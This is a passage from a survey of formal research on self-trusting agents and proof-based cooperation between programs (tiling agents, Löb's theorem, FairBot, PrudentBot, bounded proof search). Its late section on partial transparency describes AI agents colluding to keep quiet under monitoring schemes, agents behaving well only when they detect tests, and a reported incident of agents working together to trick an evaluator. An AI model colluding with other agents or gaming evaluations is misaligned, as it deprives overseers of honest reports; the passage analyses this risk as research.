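The successors also lose mathematical ability. For each starting number, PA can prove that the Goodstein sequence beginning there reaches zero, and it can prove that it has such a proof for every starting number. But it cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, which says that every Goodstein sequence reaches zero. PA+1 can prove the theorem if its soundness schema includes formulas with variables ("for every n, if A(n) is provable, then A(n)"). An agent that uses PA+1 can then prove a theorem that its successor cannot.

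### Herreshoff's infinite descent

Herreshoff found a way to continue the chain forever, using an infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, ... in which each theory contains PA and the soundness schema for the next. An agent that uses T₀ can then build one that uses T₁, which can build one that uses T₂, and so on.

In this plain form the theories are inconsistent. Adding one to every index turns a proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁, and T₀ can prove this. So T₀ proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, T₁ is too. T₀ also has an axiom that anything T₁ proves is true. T₀ can therefore prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent theory can do.

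Herreshoff made the axioms conditional on ψ(n), the statement that n is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in ZF (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation for mathematics and a much stronger theory than PA). The axioms of Tₙ now state that if ψ(n) holds, then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. For any particular n, a finite calculation confirms ψ(n), so Tₙ still proves the full soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. But the argument about raising the indices requires ψ(n) for all n at once, which amounts to the consistency of ZF, and T₀ cannot prove that.

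The resulting theories are consistent if ZF is. Suppose T₀ proved a contradiction. One of the axioms used in the proof would have to be false, and it could only be one of the new ones. Then T₁ would prove something false, so T₁ would also have a false new axiom, and so would T₂ and so on. A new axiom can be false only if its condition holds, so ψ(n) would be true for every n, and ZF would be consistent. This argument needs far less than ZF. So if T₀ did prove a contradiction, ZF would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if ZF is consistent.

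The drawback is that T₀ proves a falsehood. If someone added "ZF is consistent" to T₀, the argument about raising the indices would work again and produce a contradiction. T₀ therefore proves that ZF is *inconsistent*, meaning that some number codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. Almost all mathematicians believe that no such number exists.

Even a false belief about remote arithmetic can affect what the agent does. Suppose its goal is for a light to come on at some time, and it can start a program that looks for a contradiction in ZF and switches on the light when it finds one. T₀ proves that the search will succeed, so the agent may start it and wait forever. Goals of the form "X never happens" are less vulnerable if a finite calculation would reveal X. If X did happen, PA could prove it, so a consistent theory that contains PA could not prove that X never happens.

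### Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein's solution avoids false beliefs about arithmetic. It adds to the language a new symbol κ (kappa), which stands for a whole number that the axioms do not specify. The theory, Tκ, has this axiom for each sentence φ:

if κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

This is a weaker form of the soundness schema for Tκ itself. It applies only if κ is above zero, which Tκ cannot prove, and each use lowers κ by one.

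The proof that Tκ is consistent is a short induction on the value of κ, with the rest of the language interpreted in the ordinary way. If κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially, because their condition fails. If all the axioms hold when κ is n, then everything Tκ proves also holds when κ is n. So when κ is n + 1, everything Tκ proves holds with κ − 1 in place of κ, as the new axioms require. The axioms therefore hold of the ordinary whole numbers for every value of κ, so Tκ proves nothing false about arithmetic.

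To use this theory, an agent needs a goal that mentions κ, such as "nothing goes wrong for the next κ steps". The successor takes an action only if it has a proof in Tκ that the action is safe for κ steps. If κ is above zero, the parent can conclude from this that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. The parent can directly check the one step it takes to build the successor, and adding that step gives the κ steps its goal requires. If κ is zero, there is nothing to prove. The parent can therefore approve a successor that has the same theory and rule, and that successor can approve one of its own in the same way.

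An outside observer can conclude that the agents are safe for any number of steps, because the proof holds whatever number κ stands for, but the agents themselves cannot. As far as they can prove, their reasoning might fail after step κ, and they approve successors only because their goal does not extend beyond that step. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not present this as a realistic agent's belief system, and it is hard to say what κ would mean to such an agent.

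The need to divide the goal into steps restricts which goals an agent can pursue. Suppose an agent must ensure that a button is eventually pressed. If it fully trusted identical successors, it could leave the button alone today because its successor would see to it. The successor could reason in the same way, and if every successor did the same, nobody would ever press the button. MIRI's researchers called this the procrastination paradox. It shows that unlimited self-trust would be dangerous for some goals even if Löb's theorem allowed it. A LessWrong contributor proposed allowing only goals whose failure would become apparent after finitely many steps, which would permit "never open the valve" but exclude "press the button eventually."

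### Weaver's four kinds of trust

The logician Nik Weaver attended a MIRI workshop on reflection in logic in December 2013. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013), from the same month, describes four things a rational agent ought to be able to do, most of them adapted from the draft. In each case, the agent may act once it has established a sentence A.

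- Naturalistic trust: an assistant that uses the same theory reports that it has proved A, and the agent acts without checking the proof line by line.
- Reflective trust: the agent proves that a proof of A exists, and acts although the proof itself may be too long to write out.
- Reflectively coherent trust: the agent proves that A(n) is provable for each number n, and concludes that A(n) holds for all n.
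- Disjunctive trust: the agent proves "A is true or A is provable", and concludes A.

Weaver pointed out that a small change to the agent's rule is enough for naturalistic and reflective trust. The designer lets the agent act on a proof that A is provable, just as it would on a proof of A. The change does not help with the other two.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether some theory could provide reflectively coherent trust. Weaver showed, with an argument from earlier work, that no consistent theory of the relevant kind can. Let A(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in this theory". The theory can prove that every A(n) is provable, because either n does not code such a proof, which a finite calculation confirms, or n does, in which case the theory is inconsistent and proves everything. If the theory could then conclude that A(n) holds for all n, it would have proved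 its own consistency.

Parametric polymorphism is compatible with this result because the conclusions it allows are conditional. In all four of Weaver's cases, when A does not mention κ, an agent that uses Tκ can conclude "if κ > 0, then A", but never A by itself. The draft's methods therefore gave agents a usable substitute for these kinds of trust, as long as the agents' goals also depended on κ.

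Weaver proposed letting the agent act on any statement that is *assertible*, meaning that it has a perfect rational justification. His axioms let one infer "A is assertible" from A, and "it is assertible that A(n) holds for all n" from "each A(n) is assertible". They omit the general principle that whatever is assertible is true. They also omit the law of excluded middle for statements about assertibility, so one cannot assume that a sentence either is or is not assertible. Without these two principles, a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not assertible" causes no contradiction.

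The resulting system proves, in a single sentence, that all its own theorems are assertible. From "A is true or A is provable" it follows that A is assertible, and the same holds for statements about all numbers n. If the arithmetic it starts from is sound, the system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible, so an agent can safely act on such proofs. Long chains of successors are harder to handle, because if a successor proves that A is assertible, the parent learns only that it is assertible that A is assertible, and it has no axiom for removing the extra layer. The same LessWrong contributor thought that agents of this kind would still regard the chain as effectively finite. Weaver (2025) continued the approach in *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, combining assertibility with a truth predicate that applies to sentences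 about truth and proving the system consistent.

### Agents in a less tidy world

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff rejected an easy way around the obstacle, which was to give the agent separate rules for outward actions and for changes to its own code. An outward action would need a proof that it achieves the goal, while a change to the code would need only a proof that the new code follows the same two rules. This works in the formalism, but it depends on a sharp boundary between the agent and the world. Installing a new processor crosses that boundary, and an agent forbidden to make a certain internal change could build an external device to make the change for it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required agents to treat themselves as part of the world, which they called the naturalistic principle.

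If agents have sensors, each successor must again use a weaker theory than its parent. A successor will have readings that its parent never saw, so the parent must trust the successor's theory together with any true readings added to it later. To express this, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave the parent all of ZF. The agent that builds the parent then needs a theory stronger than ZF, and the agent before that needs a still stronger one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff expected parametric polymorphism to solve this problem too, but did not write out a proof.

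Probability also creates a problem, because a component that searches for proofs can make a bad action look good by withholding one fact. Suppose an agent accepts any bet worth at least $20 on average, and someone offers it a bet that pays $50 if a fair coin lands heads and $10 if it lands tails. The bet is worth $30 on average, so the agent accepts, but it would have refused had it known that the coin had landed tails. In logic, withholding information can do little harm, because a valid proof stays valid. The draft avoids the problem only by making the agent observe every uncertain quantity before it acts, so the agent can't act under uncertainty.

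The agents also settle for any action that is good enough. If the threshold is an expected 2 × 10¹⁵ units of value and an action worth 10¹⁶ is available, the agent may take that action with probability 30%, do nothing with probability 60%, and destroy 10¹⁶ units with probability 10%, because the average is exactly 2 × 10¹⁵. An agent that switches to any improvement it finds can also do badly. If an asteroid threatens everyone on Earth, the agent might adopt the first plan it finds, even if that plan saves only a thousand people and then shuts the agent down.

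### Sinick: one model among ten billion

Sinick, who doubted formal models of AI, asked in the discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* why the draft's model was more likely to be relevant than, say, 10¹⁰ others. He argued that one could also model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own evaluation of positions. Research on keeping China's GDP from falling might help with AI safety, but he would not bet on it. He thought that spreading concern for global welfare, or training people who already had it, would reduce the risk more efficiently.

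Yudkowsky answered that he would welcome the economic version. He said that showing how an economy could build another economy while keeping the same basic prices would offer a new angle on how goals survive self-modification. He added that a list of five important properties that the tiling design lacks would by itself justify the effort of writing the paper.

They narrowed their disagreement but did not resolve it. Sinick believed that AI research had not yet produced any program with a reasonable chance of leading to general AI, and said he would have to reconsider his position entirely if he learned otherwise. He expected MIRI's research to do some good, but less than the best alternatives. Muehlhauser reported a similar conversation with Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then at MIT, who thought that general AI was probably centuries away and that it was hard to know what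 could help. Aaronson said his view of the most pressing tasks would almost certainly change if he gave significant weight to AI arriving within a few decades. AI has since progressed enough that people can no longer justify waiting on the grounds that general AI is far away.

### Steinhardt: is the obstacle real?

Later in 2013, Steinhardt made a more technical objection in a comment on a LessWrong post by Muehlhauser about the inefficiency of theoretical research. He thought MIRI had overlooked that people predict their own future behavior reasonably well without running into Löb's theorem, and that computer scientists routinely prove things about programs even though no algorithm can settle such questions for all programs.

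Steinhardt explained how an AI could use existing methods to check a new version of its decision procedure. The AI divides the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, and assumes that one group can lead to another if at least one state in the first can lead to a state in the second. This exaggerates what can happen, so if the simplified model contains no path to disaster, there is none in reality either. Because the model is finite, the AI can check all of it. If the check fails, the AI can propose a different change. Steinhardt thought MIRI had found that a very naive strategy failed and had set out to build a whole subfield of logic to rescue it, when the sensible response was to use a less naive strategy.

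Fallenstein replied that the Löbian obstacle has nothing to do with questions that no algorithm can settle. Steinhardt had also suggested that an AI should accept a change only if it came with a proof of safety, which was where MIRI had started. Steinhardt thought such an AI would be safe because he assumed that what it proved would be true, but the AI could not reason that way about its own successor. Checking the details of the code could not replace such reasoning for long, because the first AI cannot examine the design of the millionth, which a far more intelligent machine will produce using principles that nobody yet understands. The first AI has to argue in general terms that each version builds only safe versions.

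Fallenstein imagined a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain that tries to make itself superintelligent through billions of mostly small changes while keeping its values. Fallenstein expected that an emulation relying on careful human judgment could not be confident enough in each change, so it would either let its values drift or stop well short of a billion changes. Formal proof was the only method Fallenstein knew of that might provide enough confidence.

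Fallenstein then asked whether Steinhardt believed that some form of reasoning, closer to human thought than to logic, could escape Löb's theorem and still be reliable enough. Steinhardt essentially agreed, while Fallenstein thought it possible but not very likely. Neither had an example that settled the question. Steinhardt complained that MIRI had never produced a concrete case in which the obstacle mattered, and that everything he knew from AI and program verification suggested it didn't. Fallenstein could offer toy models but no realistic self-modifying AI, because nobody knew how to write one. Fallenstein's reply does show that existing verification methods do not provide general trust in a successor's reasoning. But the claim that a safe AI needs such trust depends on the assumption that it will make huge numbers of changes with almost no room for error, and Steinhardt had the stronger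 argument about the evidence for that.

Steinhardt also thought that MIRI had oversold its results, including one of Christiano's on probability and truth, which Steinhardt found interesting in itself. Christiano agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated its significance and called his own work "plausibly but not obviously a significant contribution". But he defended the problem, writing that no known formal framework could capture an agent's thought that its decisions are good because its beliefs match reality.

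Another commenter wondered why experts in automated proof had shown so little interest. Someone on MIRI's side replied that MIRI had not yet published on the obstacle in any journal or conference proceedings. MIRI also did not expect much interest, because it thought strongly self-modifying systems were at least 15 years away.

### Vingean reflection and a working implementation

Formal publications followed in 2014 and 2015, mostly by Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who had written a detailed guide to the draft in December 2013. Their 2014 paper on self-reference in self-improving agents presented the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox as opposite failures. An agent with too little self-trust cannot justify even obviously safe changes, and one with too much can put off an important task forever. In a January 2015 technical report, they gave the name Vingean reflection to the general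 problem of reasoning reliably about an agent whose particular thoughts one cannot predict. They conceded that real agents were unlikely to rely entirely on formal proof, but considered it the best model then available of abstract reasoning about a successor. *Seeking Collaborators*, a later project description, poses the broader question of when one intelligence can trust another.

Fallenstein also worked on an implementation with Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist at Cambridge. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), they implemented the principle that if φ is provable, then φ. They used HOL4, a program that helps people write proofs in higher-order logic (HOL) and checks every step. Löb's theorem rules out this principle for a theory reasoning about itself.

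They could do this because they assumed that a large cardinal exists, which HOL cannot prove. A large cardinal is an infinite set so big that the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove there is one. With this assumption they built a model of HOL inside HOL, and wrote an algorithm that proves that a given sentence means the same inside the model as outside. Anything provable in HOL is true in the model, so it is also true outside. The extra assumption plays the same role as the "+1" in T+1, since the agent trusts a theory weaker than the one it is using. To avoid a countdown, Fallenstein and Kumar then assumed an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, which let them implement model polymorphism, a technique related to Fallenstein's earlier method and designed for verifying systems that can replace themselves.

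According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Fallenstein wanted an implementation because people who work only on the theory may misjudge where the engineering difficulties lie. The project did run into problems that were not apparent from the theory, the most important of which came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one theorem cover many types of object at once. Fallenstein and Kumar presented the work in August 2015 at a conference on interactive theorem proving in Nanjing. With a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, they planned to build toy models of agents inside HOL next.

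## From 2013: Löb's theorem as a means of cooperation between programs

Löb's theorem keeps an agent from trusting its own proofs, because PA proves "if P is provable, then P" only when it already proves P. But a programmer can choose a P for which PA does prove this conditional. Suppose a program is written to press a button if it finds a proof that it will press the button. PA can prove from the code that if such a proof exists, the program presses the button. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the program presses the button. At MIRI's workshop in April 2013, researchers used this effect to design programs that cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

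### Players that can read each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. In a typical version, each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would be better off if both cooperated.

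Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two rational players who know each other to be rational should cooperate. They face the same problem and will reason alike, so they will make the same choice, and mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. Douglas Hofstadter later called this "superrationality". The argument is controversial, partly because it assumes that similar players will choose alike.

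In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that reads its opponent's source code, cooperates if the code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that two players who both submit this program are in equilibrium, because if either switches to another program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 0 instead of 2. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs instead of actions. He also proved that program equilibria can produce any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the others could limit that player to. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025), by Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, recounts this result.

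*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) named the program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with a clique of exact copies. If two people write CliqueBots that differ by a single space, the programs defect against each other. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to work out in advance which ones deserve cooperation. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does, but if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

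### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. The diagonal lemma lets it refer to its own code. Vladimir Slepnev first proved that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This result isn't obvious, because each FairBot's action depends on a proof about the other's, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent.

To see that the proof does not depend on the two programs being identical, call them FairBot 1 and FairBot 2. Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the sentence "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". PA proves each of these lines:

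1. □A → B and □B → A. (This follows from the code, since each program cooperates if the other provably does.)
2. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). (A proof of both sentences yields a proof of each.)
3. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. A and B, by Löb's theorem.

FairBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates, and everything PA proves is true. A player who faces FairBot can therefore never get a payoff of 3, and has no reason to switch from a program that gets 2. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses this argument to show that two FairBots are in program equilibrium.

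Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages. Two versions can even search for proofs in different theories, provided that the theories have enough in common to carry out the argument. For example, one could use PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, and the other PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

James Payor found a shorter route to cooperation. His lemma states that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x. The proof takes a few lines:

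1. x → (□x → x), which is true of any sentence x.
2. □x → □(□x → x), by conditions D1 and D2 from line 1.
3. □x → x, from line 2 and the assumption.
4. □(□x → x), by D1 from line 3.
5. x, from line 4 and the assumption.

Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates", and let each program cooperate if PA proves □x → x. The lemma's assumption then holds by construction, so everyone cooperates. The programs still refer to one another, but the proof needs no further self-referential sentence like the Ψ in Löb's proof, and it does not use condition D3. The behavior is not new, because by Löb's theorem PA proves □x → x exactly when it proves x. The forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* therefore treats Payor's condition as another formula for FairBot.

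### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Bárász and colleagues considered this a defect. They imagined someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, with a small chance of causing a larger outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, the virus acts as CooperateBot, and nobody would think of spreading the infection to repay it. The example is deliberately silly, but many things can be described as players that cooperate whatever anyone else does.

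Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates with an opponent X if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

PA+1 here means PA plus the single axiom that PA is consistent, which is a weaker addition than the soundness schema in the work on successors. PrudentBot needs this axiom because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when it fails to find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so PA would have to prove its own consistency to prove that FairBot's search fails.

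PrudentBot is unexploitable, cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot. It could not do this if its choice depended only on what PA can prove about the opponent's choice against it. If PA proves that such a program cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The program then has the same information about FairBot as about CooperateBot, so it cooperates with both. PrudentBot distinguishes the two by also checking how the opponent acts against DefectBot.

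### Computing the outcome of a match

FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a class that Bárász and colleagues called modal agents. A modal agent's choice depends only on what is provable about the opponent's behavior, toward the agent itself and toward some simpler modal agents. Write X(Y) for "X cooperates with Y", and Con for "PA is consistent". Since a proof of a sentence in PA+1 amounts to a PA proof that Con implies it, the two programs are

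FairBot(X) ↔ □X(FairBot)

PrudentBot(X) ↔ □X(PrudentBot) and □(Con → not X(DefectBot)).

GL, the logic of provability, gives a mechanical way to work out what two such programs do. The method uses levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each sentence is either true or false at each level, and □A is true at a level if A is true at every lower level. No level lies below 0, so every sentence that begins with a box is true there, even □(0=1). Con is therefore false at level 0 and true from level 1 on. A modal agent's formula mentions other programs' choices only inside boxes, so the values at each level follow from the values at lower levels. The values eventually stop changing, and the final values give the programs' actual choices. If a sentence is true from level n upward, PA+n proves it. Each of these theories adds the axiom that the previous one is consistent.

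Take PrudentBot against FairBot.

1. DefectBot never cooperates, so FairBot(DefectBot) is equivalent to □(0=1). It is true at level 0 and false from level 1 on.
2. "Con → not FairBot(DefectBot)" is therefore true at every level. At level 0 Con is false, and at every higher level FairBot defects against DefectBot. Putting a box in front keeps it true everywhere, so FairBot always passes PrudentBot's test.
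3. What remains is that each program cooperates at a level if the other cooperates at all lower levels. Both cooperate at level 0, so both cooperate at level 1, and so on forever.

The programs cooperate, and PA proves that they do because that statement is true at every level, starting from 0. The same method shows why PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, and what would happen if PrudentBot used PA for both of its conditions.

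| Does the program cooperate? | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot with DefectBot | yes | no | no |
| PrudentBot with FairBot | yes | yes | yes |
| FairBot with PrudentBot | yes | yes | yes |
| PrudentBot with CooperateBot | yes | yes | no |
| PA-only PrudentBot with FairBot | yes | no | no |
| FairBot with PA-only PrudentBot | yes | yes | no |

The PA-only version fails because FairBot(DefectBot) is true at level 0, which makes "PA proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot" false from level 1 on. The PA-only version therefore defects from level 1, and FairBot defects one level later. Two of the researchers wrote a program that computes such matches and used it to check the paper's results.

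No program does best against every opponent, because an opponent can cooperate with everyone except that program. Restricting the contest to modal agents does not help much. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which does not. Bárász and colleagues thought programs like TrollBot would be rare in practice, but they could not turn that into a formal standard by which PrudentBot is optimal. In other games, programs like FairBot may agree to cooperate but have no way to choose among several cooperative outcomes. A game in which three players divide a prize by majority vote would be harder still.

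The paper's answer to whether sufficiently intelligent agents will therefore cooperate in one-shot dilemmas is "no, not yet". Its players exchange source code with perfect reliability and search for proofs without any limit. The rest of the work on these programs has largely been an attempt to relax those two assumptions.

### Searching for proofs with a limit

A real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point. Bárász and colleagues wrote that logicians already knew versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and that all the paper's results would carry over with the right parameters. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who later worked at MIRI, was not convinced. He wrote in the blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that "sometimes, things are hard to write up because they're false," and recalled that several people had told him to expect this result but he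 had never seen a satisfactory proof.

Critch (2016) then supplied a proof. The limited version of FairBot, which he and others later named DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches only proofs of at most k symbols. Write □ₖA for "A has a proof of at most k symbols", and let φ(k) be a statement about the number k. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, if the proof system can prove that □ₖφ(k) → φ(k) for every k above some number, then φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols for every sufficiently large k. If φ(k) is "DupocBot with limit k cooperates with itself", the assumption holds because DupocBot is written to cooperate when it finds such a proof. So for large enough k, both copies find the proof and cooperate.

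Each copy has to prove that the other finds a proof, which is itself a proof about the first copy's proof, and all of these proofs must fit within k symbols. They do fit when k is large, because the argument treats all values of k at once. A general proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds only about as many symbols as it takes to write k down, which is proportional to log k.

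Critch's result also covers pairs of different programs. Each must cooperate whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates, and the limit on proof length may grow with the length of the opponent's code. Any two such programs cooperate once their limits are large enough.

The published proof had a gap, which nobody reported until July 2026. Levine had asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to audit a list of open problems for his survey, and the model found the gap and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis the same month. Levine does not describe the error, but he now refers to the "internal domination" that the theorem requires, which suggests that the correction concerns the growth of the search limit. The limit must eventually exceed the length the argument needs, and apparently the proof system must also be able to prove that it does.

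The theorem does not specify how large k has to be. One step of Löb's argument turns a proof of A into a longer proof that A is provable. Critch had assumed that the new proof's length grows in proportion to the old one's. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) replaced this assumption with a theorem for a specific proof system, where the new length grows at most like the 16th power of the old. This bound suffices because the argument applies the step only to proofs whose length is a power of log k. But k may have to be very large. For instance, (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays above k until k exceeds 10³².

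Levine poses a general open problem: if the shortest proof of □P → P has k symbols, how many symbols might the shortest proof of P need? A polynomial bound with explicit constants for a standard proof system would let us calculate a proof-length limit long enough for DupocBots to cooperate. He suggests starting with two particular programs and a weak proof system, and tabulating the smallest limit at which they cooperate.

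### Surprises and open matches

In 2022 Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell published a collection of such programs, along with several matches whose outcomes they could not determine. One of the programs, CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), searches for a proof that its opponent defects, and cooperates if it finds none. Two CupodBots with large limits both defect, although CupodBot looks more trusting than DupocBot. By the same argument from Löb's theorem that makes two DupocBots cooperate, each CupodBot finds a proof that the other defects, and so defects itself.

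Duclaux and colleagues used a symmetry argument to solve the open problem of what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in DupocBot's code produces CupodBot. Their proof system adds to PA two symbols for the actions and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Swapping the symbols therefore turns every proof into another valid proof of the same length. If DupocBot finds a proof that CupodBot cooperates, CupodBot finds a proof that DupocBot defects, and if one search fails, so does the other. The two programs must therefore choose opposite actions. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length.

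The solution depends on that choice of axiom. In a system that defined cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, swapping the two might make a proof longer or invalid, so the argument would not apply.

Duclaux and colleagues also corrected the 2022 statement by Critch, Dennis and Russell that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". A proof that DIMCID defects would also prove that conditional, because "I cooperate" would be false. So if DIMCID provably defects, it defects. Löb's theorem then implies that, with a large enough limit on its proof search, it defects against everyone.

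They checked all of this in Lean 4, a proof-checking language. A. M. Berns had already formalized the 2014 paper's agents with unlimited search, but theirs was apparently the first formalization with limits on proof length. The researchers designed the definitions and the statements to be proved, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months.

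PrudentBot is the hardest of the original programs to adapt to limited proof searches. It has to prove that DupocBot defects against DefectBot, and so that a search of k symbols fails. For any given k, the proof system can prove this by checking every candidate, but nobody knows whether it can do so in about k symbols. If it can, a PrudentBot that uses the limit k for both its conditions cooperates with DupocBot and with its own copy. If it can't, PrudentBot defects against both. The 2014 version avoided the question by moving to PA+1, but with limited searches, a stronger theory can't replace a larger limit. The claim that everything would carry over was therefore premature for PrudentBot, although it was right about FairBot.

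### Simulation instead of proof

In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld proposed a program that doesn't use proofs. His "ε-grounded FairBot" cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, one simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on, but each simulation has a chance ε of ending the chain. With ε = 0.05, the chain contains 20 programs on average. The last program cooperates without running a simulation, and each of the others copies the one it simulated, so both players always cooperate.

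Against a program that cooperates with probability p, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. With the payoffs above, the opponent gets 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p on average. If ε is below 2/3, that average is highest at p = 1, where the opponent gets 2. Neither player can gain by switching to another program, so two ε-grounded FairBots are in program equilibrium.

DefectBot exploits the ε-grounded FairBot with probability ε, whereas the proof-based FairBot never loses to it. But the ε-grounded FairBot needs only enough computing power to run its opponent a number of times, rather than an enormous proof search. Its supporters also consider it more robust and, as Levine puts it, "less mind-bending". The two FairBots also cooperate with each other in equilibrium, according to Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*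 (2022), so people need not all settle on one approach.

### Partial transparency and collusion

Both approaches assume that each player sees the other's complete program. An AI agent that deals with another usually sees much less. It may be able to ask the other agent some questions, or know only that they come from the same company. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over what its opponent might be. A program then cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, its level of caution.

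Partial information about an opponent's program may not help players cooperate. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently, the only outcomes of pure equilibria are those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Testing an agent from outside has the same weakness if the agent can tell a test from the real interaction, because it can then behave well only in tests.

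Duclaux and colleagues tested eight programs, including DupocBot and CupodBot, at transparencies from 0, where a program learns nothing about its opponent, to 1, where it learns exactly which program it faces. They also simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With α = 0.8 and one measure of similarity between programs, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. With α = 0.5 the threshold was 0.14, and with α = 1 cooperation required full transparency.

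These figures describe eight small programs chosen by the researchers, and some of the outcomes depend on a guess about the open question of proof length. Under the opposite guess, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but not through a single threshold. The general tendency is therefore more credible than the thresholds. The experiments do not show whether language models would have a threshold, or where it would be.

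Duclaux and colleagues worry that this cooperation could undermine some proposals for keeping AI safe, in which one AI agent checks another's work or argues against it. If each agent has something to gain by reporting the other, but both prefer that neither does, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and mutual cooperation means that both keep quiet. The people who rely on the reports would want the agents to defect by reporting each other. For such cases, Duclaux and colleagues suggest limiting what the agents can learn about each other.

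As a sign that the danger is real, they cite the July 2026 hacking incident at the AI platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some agents ended their own runs to get information for others, which looks irrational for each agent individually. The incident shows that AI agents can collude even when doing so puts them at some disadvantage, but it is not evidence that they do so by proving things about each other's code.

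## 2013 to 2016: probabilistic truth and reflective oracles

The tiling agents and FairBot act on proofs, so all they can learn about a sentence is whether they have a proof of it. At MIRI's first workshop, in November 2012, Christiano proposed letting an agent assign probabilities to sentences instead, including sentences about those probabilities. Tarski's theorem shows that a language like PA's can't define its own truth. Christiano thought such a language might still describe the probabilities of its own sentences almost exactly, and Yudkowsky hoped this would remove the Löbian obstacle.

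### A language that describes its own probabilities

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász wrote the resulting paper, "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" (2013). An excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* lists the usual responses to Tarski's theorem. Most logicians discuss the truth of one language's sentences in a second, richer language. Others accept that some sentences, such as the liar, are neither true nor false. Christiano and his co-authors found the second response unsatisfying because it also leaves many harmless sentences about the language itself undefined, and the language cannot express which ones.

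Their construction starts with a theory T, such as PA, and adds a new symbol Pr to its language. A function P then assigns a probability to every sentence of the enlarged language. They require P to be coherent:

- P gives probability 1 to every logical truth and the same probability to equivalent sentences.
- For any two sentences, P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

P must also give probability 1 to everything T proves. One can think of P as a random choice of a complete, consistent extension of T, where P(φ) is the probability that the extension contains φ.

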